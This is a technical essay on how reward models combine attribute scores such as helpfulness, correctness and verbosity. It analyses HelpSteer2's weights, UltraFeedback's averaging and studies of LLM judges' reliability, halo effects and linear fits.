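Someone whose preferences fail additive independence doesn't have to give up addition altogether. Fishburn's generalized additive independence model adds functions of groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. If clarity matters more in correct answers but length matters the same in all of them, the utility could be

u = f(correctness, clarity) + g(length).

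The function f can take any shape. For example, it can count clarity only if correctness passes a threshold. In general, u(x) is a sum of terms u_S(x_S), one for each chosen group S. Bacchus and Grove prove that a person's utility function has this form exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles with the same probability distribution over each group's values. In this example, the rater must care how often each combination of correctness and clarity occurs, but not which of those combinations come with long answers. To test this, one would offer her two gambles with the same mixture of correctness-clarity combinations and the same mixture of lengths, but paired differently, and check that she is indifferent between them.

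The model is easy to use in training because a reward model scores one response at a time. The developer can look up a single value for the response's combination of correctness and clarity and add it to the term for length. The average reward then depends on how often correctness and clarity occur in the same response.

Choosing which interactions to include takes more work. With five attributes on five-level scales, scoring each attribute separately takes 25 values, adding up terms for all ten pairs takes 250, and a full table of combinations takes 3,125. Bacchus and Grove suggest drawing a graph with a line between two attributes if the person cares whether their levels occur together when everything else is fixed. Attributes without a line between them never need to share a term, so a rater's answers about pairs can be used to keep the model small.

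The individual terms are hard to interpret because one can move value between overlapping groups of attributes without changing any total. Grabisch and Labreuche give the example of x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂), which never falls when a non-negative score rises. A standard way of splitting it up rewrites the maximum as x₁ + x₂ − min(x₁, x₂), and the term −min(x₁, x₂) falls as the first two attributes improve. A developer who read that term alone would conclude that the user dislikes both. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that if a model has only single and paired terms, and a higher score never lowers the total, one can always choose terms that never fall either. The number of constraints needed to fit the model then grows with the square of the number of attributes instead of exponentially.

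## HelpSteer2: five human-rated attributes and a searched set of weights

In June 2024 NVIDIA released HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people scored 21,362 responses, most of them written by language models, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on these scores took first place on RewardBench, a popular public ranking of reward models. Like many developers, NVIDIA adds up attribute scores, but it also published its rating guidelines, agreement figures, correlations and weights, so anyone can check these five attributes against the decision analysts' requirements.

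### From ratings to a single score

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its 10,681 prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share conversations with ChatGPT, and pairs each prompt with two responses. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on each attribute. At least three people rated every response, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team then trained two reward models to predict the five scores, one built on Meta's open model Llama 3 70B and the other on NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model.

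The attributes came from *HelpSteer*, an earlier dataset by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023). The researchers feared that a model trained only on people's overall choices would learn to prefer long answers, even unhelpful ones, so they had raters score length separately to let a model distinguish it from quality.

HelpSteer2 combines five predictions into one number, using the weights that a search found to work best on RewardBench's test pairs. In each pair, one response is labelled better than the other. In the table below, agreement is 0 if raters agree only as much as expected by chance, and 1 if they agree fully.

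| Attribute | Agreement, first ratings | Agreement, final data | Mean score | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight, 70B | Weight, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.943 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.498 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.181 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
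| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.060 | −0.4 | −0.33 |

The 0.3 in the last column corrects what looks like a misprint. The paper lists ten weights for the 340B model: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. But the model has nine outputs, four of them unused, and the corresponding list for the 70B model has nine weights. Most likely, "0, 3" should read 0.3. A helpfulness weight of 3 would be about four times the weight on correctness and far outside the range from −1 to 1 that the same group searched for its next five-attribute model (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*).

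The scored worked examples in the guidelines show how the weights affect the total. In one, the user quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether it contains religious comments. In another, the user wants a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. The totals in the next table use the 70B weights.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Total |
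|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| A full sentence saying there are none | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6.7 |
| A list of about twenty eczema measures | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.75 |
| A claim that eczema shows a tainted body and soul | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

The weighted sum is higher for the better response in both pairs. Most sensible weights would give the same result for the eczema pair. The yes/no pair is closer, and it shows a fault in the list of attributes.

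### Helpfulness repeats the other attributes

The guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so raters scoring it have already taken account of whether the answer is right, clear and suitably long. The set is therefore redundant by its own definitions. The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness is consistent with this but does not prove it on its own, since some of it could come from a halo effect, in which raters' overall impressions influence their other scores.

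One can estimate how much the overlap matters. Across the dataset, a response that scores one point higher on correctness scores on average

0.943 × 1.2703 / 1.2689 ≈ 0.94

points higher on helpfulness, where the last two numbers are the standard deviations. If helpfulness moves with correctness in this way, an extra point of correctness adds

0.8 + 0.65 × 0.94 ≈ 1.4

to the total. The effective weight of correctness is thus about 1.4, not 0.8. This figure describes how the scores move together across responses. Correcting a single error in a given response might change its helpfulness by more or less.

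Double counting doesn't by itself produce a wrong ranking, since a developer may want correctness to have an effective weight of 1.4. But it makes the weights misleading to anyone who reads or changes them. If a developer wanted correctness to count half as much and cut its stated weight from 0.8 to 0.4, its effective weight would fall only from 1.4 to 1.0.

The set also counts length twice. In the yes/no example, both answers score 4 on correctness and coherence, so the sentence must have scored a point lower on helpfulness because it was longer or more elaborate than the question required. That lowers its total by 0.65. The verbosity weight subtracts another 0.8 and the complexity weight adds 0.55, which leaves the sentence 0.9 behind. The guidelines' example thus shows raters already lowering helpfulness for length, which makes the separate penalty redundant.

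This does not show up in the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness, which is only 0.06. Wang and colleagues interpret the low correlation as a sign that length had little influence on the raters. It could also be low because extra length made some answers less helpful, as with the full sentence in the yes/no example, and others more helpful.

Verbosity also has smaller overlaps with coherence and correctness. Under the guidelines, repetition lowers a response's coherence score. It also raises the verbosity score, which has a negative weight. Irrelevant material counts against correctness and also makes the response longer.

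The simplest remedy is to keep either helpfulness, the overall rating, or its parts. Keeping the parts works only if they cover nearly everything in the overall rating. In the 2023 data, the other four attributes together explained 73% of the variance in helpfulness. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains about 89%, since its correlation with helpfulness is 0.943. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on a five-level scale, and some of it is disagreement between raters.

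Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one model on all five attributes, with searched weights, and another on only the overall rating, helpfulness. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the five-attribute model 92.4. This is roughly a tie, since the five-attribute model was slightly better on the hardest conversational pairs. But the five-attribute model did not score higher overall, even though its weights had been tuned and the helpfulness model had none to tune. The team also noted that training on helpfulness alone removes any worry about conflicts between objectives.

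### What the scores measure

The raters agreed well on helpfulness and correctness and much less on the other three attributes. The agreement figure is a weighted Cohen's κ,

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance),

so a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. Coherence has a low κ partly because most responses were coherent. When nearly every score is 3 or 4, chance alone produces a lot of agreement, and raters have little left to agree about. That excuse doesn't apply to complexity or verbosity, whose averages lie near the middle of the scale.

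The final agreement figures also make the scales look more reliable than they are. The team clarified its guidelines during the project, which made the ratings more consistent, but it also kept only the three ratings per response that agreed most and removed raters who often disagreed with others. It then dropped about a tenth of the samples because their helpfulness scores were too far apart. In all, it discarded about half the ratings. The κ of 0.791 describes only the raters and responses that remained, and a newly hired rater would probably agree with them less.

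Scores can be reliable and still measure something other than what their name suggests. The correctness scale also covers completeness, so a response can lose points for a false statement or an omission. A response that scores 3 is missing a little information but isn't misleading, while one that scores 2 may contain false statements. For a medical question, the drop from 3 to 2 could matter far more than the drop from 4 to 3, but the weighted sum lowers the reward by 0.8 for each. A single-attribute utility function with a steeper step between 2 and 3 would fix this without changing the list of attributes or asking the raters for anything new.

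A verbosity score of 4 likewise covers both rambling repetition and what the guidelines call "rich and insightful detail". Raters can apply this definition consistently, but the score does not distinguish useful length from padding, so the same weight applies to both.

Complexity runs from language a child could follow to language an expert would use, and neither end is better in general. In 2023, Wang and colleagues included it because people tend to trust experts more. By that account, complexity is a sign of something valuable rather than valuable in itself, and a positive weight on it rewards sounding like an expert. They included verbosity because it correlates with people's preferences, which may be because longer responses contain more relevant information. Decision analysts would then call verbosity a means to helpfulness, which is already on the list.

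### What the list leaves out

Raters also judged a sixth attribute, safety, as pass or fail. The answer that blamed eczema on a tainted soul failed. The reward models don't predict this score, so the failure has no direct effect on the answer's total of 2.7.

NVIDIA's 2023 paper names helpfulness and safety as the two main objectives for general-purpose models, and calls its list of attributes "not exhaustive". The model NVIDIA trained at that time also predicted toxicity, quality, creativity and humour, using labels from a different dataset, but HelpSteer2 left these four outputs unused. The HelpSteer2 team also removed unsafe material from the dataset, so its reward models had few examples to teach them that a polished but dangerous answer is bad.

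The 70B model nevertheless chose the preferred response in 92.8% of RewardBench's safety pairs, which mostly test whether a reward model favours refusing a dangerous request. The team found this surprising and suggested that helpful responses tend to be safe. The weights may also have contributed, since the search for them covered these pairs. Refusals are often short, so a penalty on verbosity would tend to favour them. If that penalty contributed to the score, the model would be choosing many refusals because they are short rather than because the request is dangerous, and it could fail to reject a short harmful answer.

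For ordinary requests, the list looks more complete. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had raters compare the same responses in pairs and write down why they preferred one. A language model then sorted these explanations by topic. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8%. Style, such as friendliness or humour, came up in only 5.9%. However, these raters had just scored the five attributes and had guidelines on what to consider, so their explanations are weak evidence of what ordinary users would mention.

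The low figure for complexity is also relevant to whether the set is minimal. Complexity's weight of 0.55 multiplied by its standard deviation of 0.70 gives 0.38, compared with 0.29 for coherence. Differences in complexity therefore affect the total more than differences in coherence do, although raters mentioned coherence almost four times as often.

### Whose preferences the weights express

Fitting weights to choices is an accepted method in decision analysis. If someone chooses between enough pairs of options, an analyst can work out which trade-offs would explain her choices. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, which is plenty to estimate five weights. The difficulty is that no single person, or even a defined group, made the choices.

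The benchmark covers conversations, mathematics, programming and dangerous requests, and its overall score is the average over four categories. Some labels come from people and others from GPT-4, a language model. In mathematics and programming, the better response is the correct one. The relative influence of these judgments depends on how the benchmark groups the pairs of responses, so a different grouping could produce different weights from the same judgments.

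The two columns of weights provide further evidence because they differ, even though both reward models learned from the same ratings and the team fitted both sets of weights to the same benchmark. Every scale runs from 0 to 4, so the weights are directly comparable. Ignoring signs, helpfulness has 23% of the total weight in the 70B model but only 13% in the 340B model. A person's trade-off between helpfulness and correctness can't depend on the size of the network that predicts the scores. The search probably compensates for each network's prediction errors, and it can move weight between helpfulness and correctness with little effect on the ranking because the two are so closely correlated. The weights are therefore better understood as settings that make a particular predictor accurate on a particular test than as a person's trade-offs.

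RewardBench can't determine everything that training needs either, because its pairs show only which response should score higher, and reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. The benchmark also includes no choices between gambles.

When the HelpSteer2 team trained language models, it used a different formula, which it called the goodness score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

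In one method, the team generated ten responses to each prompt and trained the model to prefer the one with the highest goodness score to the one with the lowest. In another, it rescaled the score using the mean and standard deviation of the HelpSteer2 responses and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The score's three weights match those of the 70B model, but it omits complexity and verbosity. The paper justifies this formula, like the earlier one, by how well it separates better from worse responses on RewardBench. The paper therefore uses one sum to measure the reward model and a different one to train with it, but doesn't explain why the same preferences should lead to both.

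Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA later called the benchmark "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, some of which score above 95% (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). They also point out that some pairs contain accidental clues to which response is better. In the mathematics pairs, for instance, the better responses put the final answer in a box and the worse ones mark it with a different symbol. Weights tuned on such pairs could partly reflect these clues.

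### The best length for an answer

A weight of −0.4 on verbosity means that, with the other scores fixed, a shorter answer always gets a higher reward. That is right for the yes/no question, where "No" was all the user needed. It is probably wrong for the eczema request, because someone who asks for ways to prevent and treat a condition may want a long list, and three good suggestions could leave out the one that would have worked.

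In the published eczema example, the long answer scored higher on helpfulness than the short one, but the short one was also false and unsafe, so the difference can't be attributed to length alone. A proper test would compare a short and a long list that are equally correct and coherent. If people preferred the long list for this prompt and the short answer to the yes/no question, the value of length would depend on the prompt. A weighted sum could still be adequate within each prompt, but the weights would need to vary between prompts, as they do in some later reward models.

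Raters score verbosity relative to what the user asked for, so two responses with the same number of words can get different scores. This adjustment doesn't remove the dependence on the prompt. For the yes/no question, the raters preferred the answer that scored 0 to the full sentence, which scored 2, defined on the scale as an average length given the request.

The value of length could instead depend on the other attributes, in which case no choice of weights would capture it. A reader who welcomes detail in a correct answer would probably not want another page of the answer about tainted souls. This preference violates even weak separability.

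Complexity raises the same problem. The answer about tainted souls gets nothing for correctness but 1.35 for coherence and 1.1 for complexity, which together make up most of its total of 2.7. Rewriting it in the language of a medical specialist could raise its complexity score from 2 to 4 and add another 1.1 to the total. A doctor may welcome expert language in a correct answer, but it makes a false answer more dangerous. Representing that preference would require a term that depends on correctness and complexity together. Nobody asked the raters to make these comparisons with the other scores held fixed, so the published data can't show how common such preferences are.

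The later comparison guidelines are a better guide to what NVIDIA wanted. Raters were to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to follow the higher priority when these conflicted. They were to prefer the shorter of two answers if the two were tied in everything else. Extra length could still count in an answer's favor when it added something. In one example from the guidelines, the longer of two correct explanations of photosynthesis is rated slightly better, partly because it contains additional facts.

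Taken strictly, this order of priorities conflicts with the searched weights. With the other scores fixed, gaining two points of coherence adds 0.9, which outweighs the 0.8 lost with one point of correctness. Weights can enforce strict priority among whole-number scores if they are far enough apart. For four attributes scored from 0 to 4, weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1 are enough, because the lower attributes together can never make up for one point on a higher one. No fixed weights can guarantee strict priority with the decimal scores that reward models produce.

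HelpSteer2 treats length in three ways. The RewardBench sum penalises it, and the goodness score leaves it out. A third training method teaches the language model to produce responses with requested attribute scores. The team requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 for complexity and verbosity, and found that this worked better than requesting 4 for everything. A target in the middle of the scale requires a curve that peaks there, but the RewardBench sum uses a straight line.

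The penalty on length may also affect how NVIDIA's 340B model scores on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. The right answer is the more detailed one in easy pairs and the more concise one in hard pairs. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares nine reward models on the benchmark. The 340B model was the best on hard pairs, at 56.1%, and the worst on easy pairs, at 81.0%. A reward model that favours concise answers would tend to produce this pattern.

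### Averaging the scores without weights

Zhang and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 in their own method, SMORM. It gives one network two sets of outputs, a single score trained on people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and scores for the five HelpSteer2 attributes. Because the two sets share the underlying network, training one can improve the other. A developer can use the single score, the plain average of the attribute scores, or an average that combines the two.

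The plain average gives each attribute a weight of 0.2, including verbosity, so longer answers now gain points. Applied to the guidelines' ratings, it gives "No" a score of 2.4 and the full sentence 2.8. It therefore wrongly ranks the full sentence higher, even though the raters gave "No" a higher rating for overall quality. Using equal weights instead of searching for them is still a judgment about trade-offs, and in this case it rewards length and complexity for their own sake.

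Joint training still made the plain average much more accurate than training on the attributes alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 79.9% on RewardBench and from 52.0% to 64.4% on RM-Bench. The attribute-only average had been only slightly better on RM-Bench than guessing, which would score 50%.

Part of the reason was noise in the style scores. On RM-Bench's normal pairs, the right and wrong answers have the same style, so their complexity and verbosity scores should be almost equal. In the attribute-only model, the differences between the paired answers' scores had a variance of 1.29 for complexity and 0.55 for verbosity, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness. Errors in the style scores could therefore outweigh a real difference in quality. Joint training reduced the two style variances to 0.11 and 0.08.

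The verbosity score seems to have stopped measuring verbosity during joint training. On the hard pairs, where the right answer is the concise one, the jointly trained model gave the right answer a verbosity score 0.33 higher on average than the wrong one. On the easy pairs, where the right answer is longer, it scored the right answer 0.30 lower. Unless the normalisation in the published table reversed the sign, the model gave shorter answers higher verbosity scores. This change may be part of the reason the average became more accurate. It is fine for predicting choices, but it would mislead a developer who read the scores to find out why a response did well.

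Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the two kinds of output help each other. If r is the single score and m the average attribute score, they show under certain assumptions that

m ≥ c·r − ε,

where c and ε are constants. One assumption is that, added up over all the attributes, higher scores go with responses people prefer. This allows some attributes to go with worse responses, as long as the others make up for them. The theorem gives a floor for the average and nothing more. Of two responses, the one with the higher single score has the higher floor but may still have the lower average, and the theorem doesn't protect any particular attribute, such as correctness.

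The team then tested the effects of optimising a language model against these rewards. It trained small models with reinforcement learning, and separately tried best-of-n selection with up to 405 responses per prompt. It measured real quality with a larger reward model trained on far more human preferences. In the harder version of the test, the prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data.

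Training against an ordinary single-score reward model raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With SMORM's single score as the reward, all five attributes rose. SMORM itself produced these attribute scores, which is a reason for caution, but the separate judge's ratings also improved steadily. When GPT-4o compared the resulting policies in one setting, it chose the one trained with SMORM's single score 75.7% of the time and the ordinary one 23.8%.

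SMORM's single score did about as well as the combined average under optimisation, so the attribute ratings were useful even when no attribute score entered the reward. The conditions for summing attribute scores no longer apply when the ratings only help train the network. The ratings still need to be reliable, and they still don't cover attributes left out of the set. A cruder method, which trained the two kinds of model separately and added their outputs, did worse in best-of-n selection than the ordinary single-score model alone.

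### Overall judgments replace the attributes

HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's next large dataset of comparisons, came out in March 2025 and has no attribute ratings. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of responses. They chose one of six answers, ranging from the first response being much better to the second being much better, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. The finished dataset has 40,476 comparisons covering general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English.

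The criteria now vary with the task. Raters of programming answers had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed accepted style, and raters of non-English tasks had to penalise responses in the wrong language. A fixed list of five attributes has no obvious place for these criteria. An overall judgment can account for them and any interaction between them, and it needs no weights. But it doesn't show how a rater made the trade-offs, so a developer can't correct a trade-off she thinks is wrong.

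One of the new reward models again favoured longer answers, the problem that had led NVIDIA to score attributes separately. Wang and colleagues trained this model on the English comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench. When both answers were concise, it scored the right one higher 84.6% of the time, but when the wrong answer was verbose, it did so only 59.8% of the time. A model trained only on the comparisons in other languages fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%, so overall judgments don't inevitably teach a reward model to favour length. Yet the English model was more successful when used to train a policy. It raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a test in which a language model judges answers to difficult requests, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the other reward model raised it only to 69.8.

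## UltraFeedback and JudgeProfile: attributes scored by language models

Paying a thousand people to rate responses is slow and expensive, so many developers use a language model, called a judge, instead. The judge receives a prompt, a response and a description of each scale, and writes a score for each. Adding another score takes little extra work, which tempts developers to use long lists of attributes. Measurability has to be checked first, because it makes little sense to ask whether scores can be added together before knowing what they measure.

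### UltraFeedback's four scores

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known dataset of this kind in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts and sampled four responses to each from a pool of 17 models of very different strength. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each level. To keep the scoring consistent, they showed GPT-4 all four responses to a prompt together and required a reason for each score. In a separate step, GPT-4 critiqued each response individually and gave it an overall score.

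UltraFeedback averages the four scores to get a reward, weighting each attribute at 0.25, and many later users of the dataset do the same. But the attributes' definitions overlap. A helpful response is useful and correct, a truthful one fits real-world knowledge and doesn't contradict itself, and an honest one expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge. A confident false statement can therefore lose points on three of the four attributes, so the average has the same redundancy as HelpSteer2's weighted sum.

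Expressing doubt is good in an answer that may be wrong but annoying in one that is plainly right, so a separate "expresses uncertainty" attribute would interact with truthfulness. The definition of honesty avoids this problem by scoring whether the doubt fits the facts, which puts the interaction inside a single attribute, where adding attribute scores can't distort it. However, the judge must know the facts to score honesty, so one factual mistake by the judge can spoil the scores for both honesty and truthfulness.

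Averaging also lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. A response that scores 1 on truthfulness and 5 on everything else averages 4, the same as a response with four 4s. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) instead applies minimum scores to the same ratings. In one test, a response counts as correct only if honesty and truthfulness are both 5, however helpful it is. In another, helpfulness and instruction following must both be at least 4.

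The set has no safety attribute. Cui and colleagues added no conversations aimed at safety, and they warn that models trained on the data could still produce toxic answers.

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of four attribute scores and another on a single overall score, adding the same extra data to both, and tested them on four sets of human preferences. The first model reached 71.0% accuracy and the second 69.9%. About three quarters of the gap came from one test set, on which they scored 65.2% and 62.0%. Splitting the judgment into four may have made it more precise. But GPT-4 saw the four responses side by side only when it scored the separate attributes, which alone could explain the difference.

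On 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, GPT-4's overall preferences agreed with those of individual student raters 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another (55% to 58%). The students only judged which response was better, so these figures can't show that the truthfulness score measures truthfulness.

### How steady the scores are

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges give the same response a single quality rating in each of ten runs with different random seeds. The ratings varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, where a small change can create a tie or reverse the order of two responses.

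The numbers assigned to the levels also affect judges' ratings. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the levels while keeping their descriptions, then converted the new scores back to the old scale. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give the same ratings, apart from normal variation between runs. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores agreed with the originals no better than two ordinary runs agreed with each other, and usually worse.

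Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 judges on student essays and fixed the hypotheses before collecting data. On 977 Brazilian practice essays, marked out of 1,000, the average marks of the harshest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points. Correlation with the human marks, the usual measure of quality, hardly differed between judges, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56. Scoring an essay once or twice was enough to make a judge consistent with itself, but not to make it accurate. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human marks than two trained raters were from each other.

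A judge that is equally harsh on every response does no damage in a weighted sum, because it lowers every total by the same amount. Changing judges halfway through scoring does cause damage, because some judges are harsher than others. The average mark fell by 133 points between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. If a developer scored half of a dataset with each version, the reward model would partly learn which version had done the scoring.

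### Separate attributes or one impression

A judge's scores on four attributes can be consistent and still all reflect the same overall impression. *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026) used a Llama 3 judge to rank summaries of Java code on five criteria. The rankings on accuracy, adequacy, code context and design pattern each correlated with the aggregate ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while the ranking on conciseness correlated at 0.40.

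Any criterion correlates with a total that includes it. If five criteria were unrelated and equally weighted, each would correlate with the total at about 0.45. But if the aggregate ranking behaves like a plain sum, the published figures imply an average correlation of about 0.82 among the four content criteria, and only about 0.15 between each of them and conciseness. The judge effectively gave something close to two scores, one for content and one for brevity. The agreement among the content criteria could be a halo effect, or the scores could be accurate, if the summaries that got the facts right also tended to cover the design pattern.

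Separating these explanations requires an estimate of each text's quality. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that accounts for the quality of each essay, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each scale, and then correlated the residuals. Judges looked worse than trained human raters in the first comparison. Their residual correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.15 for the human raters, a difference just large enough to pass the margin set in advance. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the human raters had marked English ones, on different scales.

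When the judges marked the English essays on the human raters' own scales, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges, median | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Sunkavalli leaves the question open. The measure is unstable, because the same human raters had received values between 0 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to them alone. The more useful finding for developers is that asking for each score in a separate call cut the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper judges. At least part of the halo therefore came from producing all the scores at once.

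In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report correlations near zero between most pairs of dimensions scored by a language model. The model, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on experts' scores, rated 2,000 pieces of feedback on students' programming work along 16 dimensions, such as specificity, tone and factual error. The experts' own scores on 200 pieces tended to rise and fall together across dimensions. Qian and colleagues attribute the experts' pattern to the halo effect and think the model applied each criterion separately.

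The correlations may also be low because the scores varied so little. Average content quality ranged from 91 to 99 out of 100 across the ten models that wrote the feedback. Random scoring would also produce low correlations. On the content dimensions, judges that only received instructions agreed with the experts hardly more than chance would produce, with κ between −0.02 and 0.08. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.32, still below the human coders' average of 0.49.

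So neither high nor low correlations show whether a judge measures separate attributes. Changing one attribute at a time is a more direct test. If a developer inserts a false date into a good answer, the truthfulness score should fall and the clarity score should not change.

### What agreement between judges measures

In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 judges score 1,000 responses each from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The average correlation between two judges was 0.71 on UltraFeedback and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. This might mean that UltraFeedback's attributes are better defined or easier to measure.

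To see why this doesn't follow, suppose each judge's score is the sum of the response's true level q, an error e that all judges share, and an error n of the judge's own. If these are unrelated and equally large for every judge, the correlation between two judges is

(Var q + Var e) / (Var q + Var e + Var n).

Shared error raises the correlation exactly as much as true quality does. If every judge mistakes a confident tone for truthfulness, they will agree about which responses are truthful and be wrong in the same cases. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that neither a judge's reliability nor its validity puts a bound on the other.

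Acharya and colleagues explain the higher figure by noting that UltraFeedback's reference labels come from GPT-4, and that judges trained on similar material converge. The labels can't have raised the correlation directly, because it compares the judges only with each other. But the choice of responses could have raised it, since UltraFeedback includes responses from both weak and strong models, which may differ more in quality. That would increase Var q and make the same judges agree more.

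Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after correcting for how each judge used the scale. Five related models therefore provide fewer than five independent opinions. Comparing judges with human labels is a better check, but still not conclusive. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, methods that were blind to the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

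Some attributes are easier for judges to score than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges' scores with HelpSteer2's human ratings and found the best agreement on verbosity. A judge can assess verbosity from the response alone but needs outside knowledge to assess correctness.

### How much of a verdict a sum recovers

If the attribute scores are good enough, one can ask how well a weighted sum of them predicts which response a judge prefers overall. The largest study of this, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It asked 21 judges which response was better overall, and which had more of each of 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to warmth. Each attribute had its own call, and the judges saw each pair in both orders, for 182.7 million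 calls in all. An answer that changed with the order counted as no answer.

Even judges that preferred different responses agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that both had answered consistently. The average hides large differences. These are the figures for 19 judges, leaving out two small models that mostly picked whichever response came second:

| Attribute | Agreement between judges that chose different winners |
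|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96% |
| Harmfulness | 94% |
| Clarity | 72% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66% |
| Factual accuracy | 64% |
| Calibration (confidence that fits the facts) | 63% |

Agreement by chance would be about 50%. The judges' agreement was lowest where the facts mattered most. It also depends on discarding inconsistent answers. With a single reading of each pair, the judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7% of the time.

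Cao and colleagues then fitted one weight per attribute for each judge:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))),

where dᵢ is 1 if response A has more of attribute i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The constant b allows for a general lean towards A or B. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum inside it, and the fitting procedure penalised large weights to keep them stable. On pairs left out of the fitting, the formula predicted 82% of the judges' verdicts on average, with a range from 72% to 87%.

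It is hard to tell whether the missing 18% counts against addition. Each judge gave its overall verdict only once per pair, so we don't know how often it would repeat that verdict. If repeating the question would change one verdict in ten, no formula can predict close to 100% of them. The inputs also record only which response has more of an attribute, so they don't distinguish a trivial error from a dangerous one. Interactions between attributes, or weights that vary with the prompt, could account for some of the rest. Cao and colleagues say that a good linear fit doesn't mean the judges combine attributes linearly, and they leave richer models to future work.

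One comparison in JudgeProfile gives a rough idea of what a weighted sum of attributes might miss. Fitting new weights to the datasets' own preference labels, separately for each source, raised average accuracy across the 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%. JudgeProfile also reports fine-tuning four of the judges on the same labels with LoRA, which updates only a small number of parameters. A fine-tuned judge doesn't have to combine attributes by adding them. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better than new weights on three judges, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and worse on the fourth, by 3.6. Fine-tuning can also change how a model assesses each attribute, so interactions between attributes explain at most part of its advantage.

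A direct test would add interaction terms to the sum and see whether predictions improve. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes two regressions of this kind. The first predicts a judge's overall score from a weighted sum of its criterion scores, and the second adds the square of each score and the product of each pair. The published measure is the larger of the two R² values, where R² is the share of variance a regression explains. Adding terms to a least-squares regression never lowers R² on the same data, so readers can't tell from the larger value how much the products contributed.

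The measure is still an upper bound on the share of variation in overall scores that the plain sum explains. It ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores explain at most a tenth of the variation, even with pairwise interactions included. The rest comes from noise, considerations outside the list, or a more complicated rule.

JudgeProfile also gives evidence on how many attributes a list needs. For the four judges in the fine-tuning comparison, six attributes gave between 70% and 87% of the accuracy gained with all 87 attributes, although the six could differ between datasets. Many of the 87 are closely related, such as verbosity, elaboration and level of detail, so their separate weights are as hard to interpret as HelpSteer2's weights on helpfulness and correctness.

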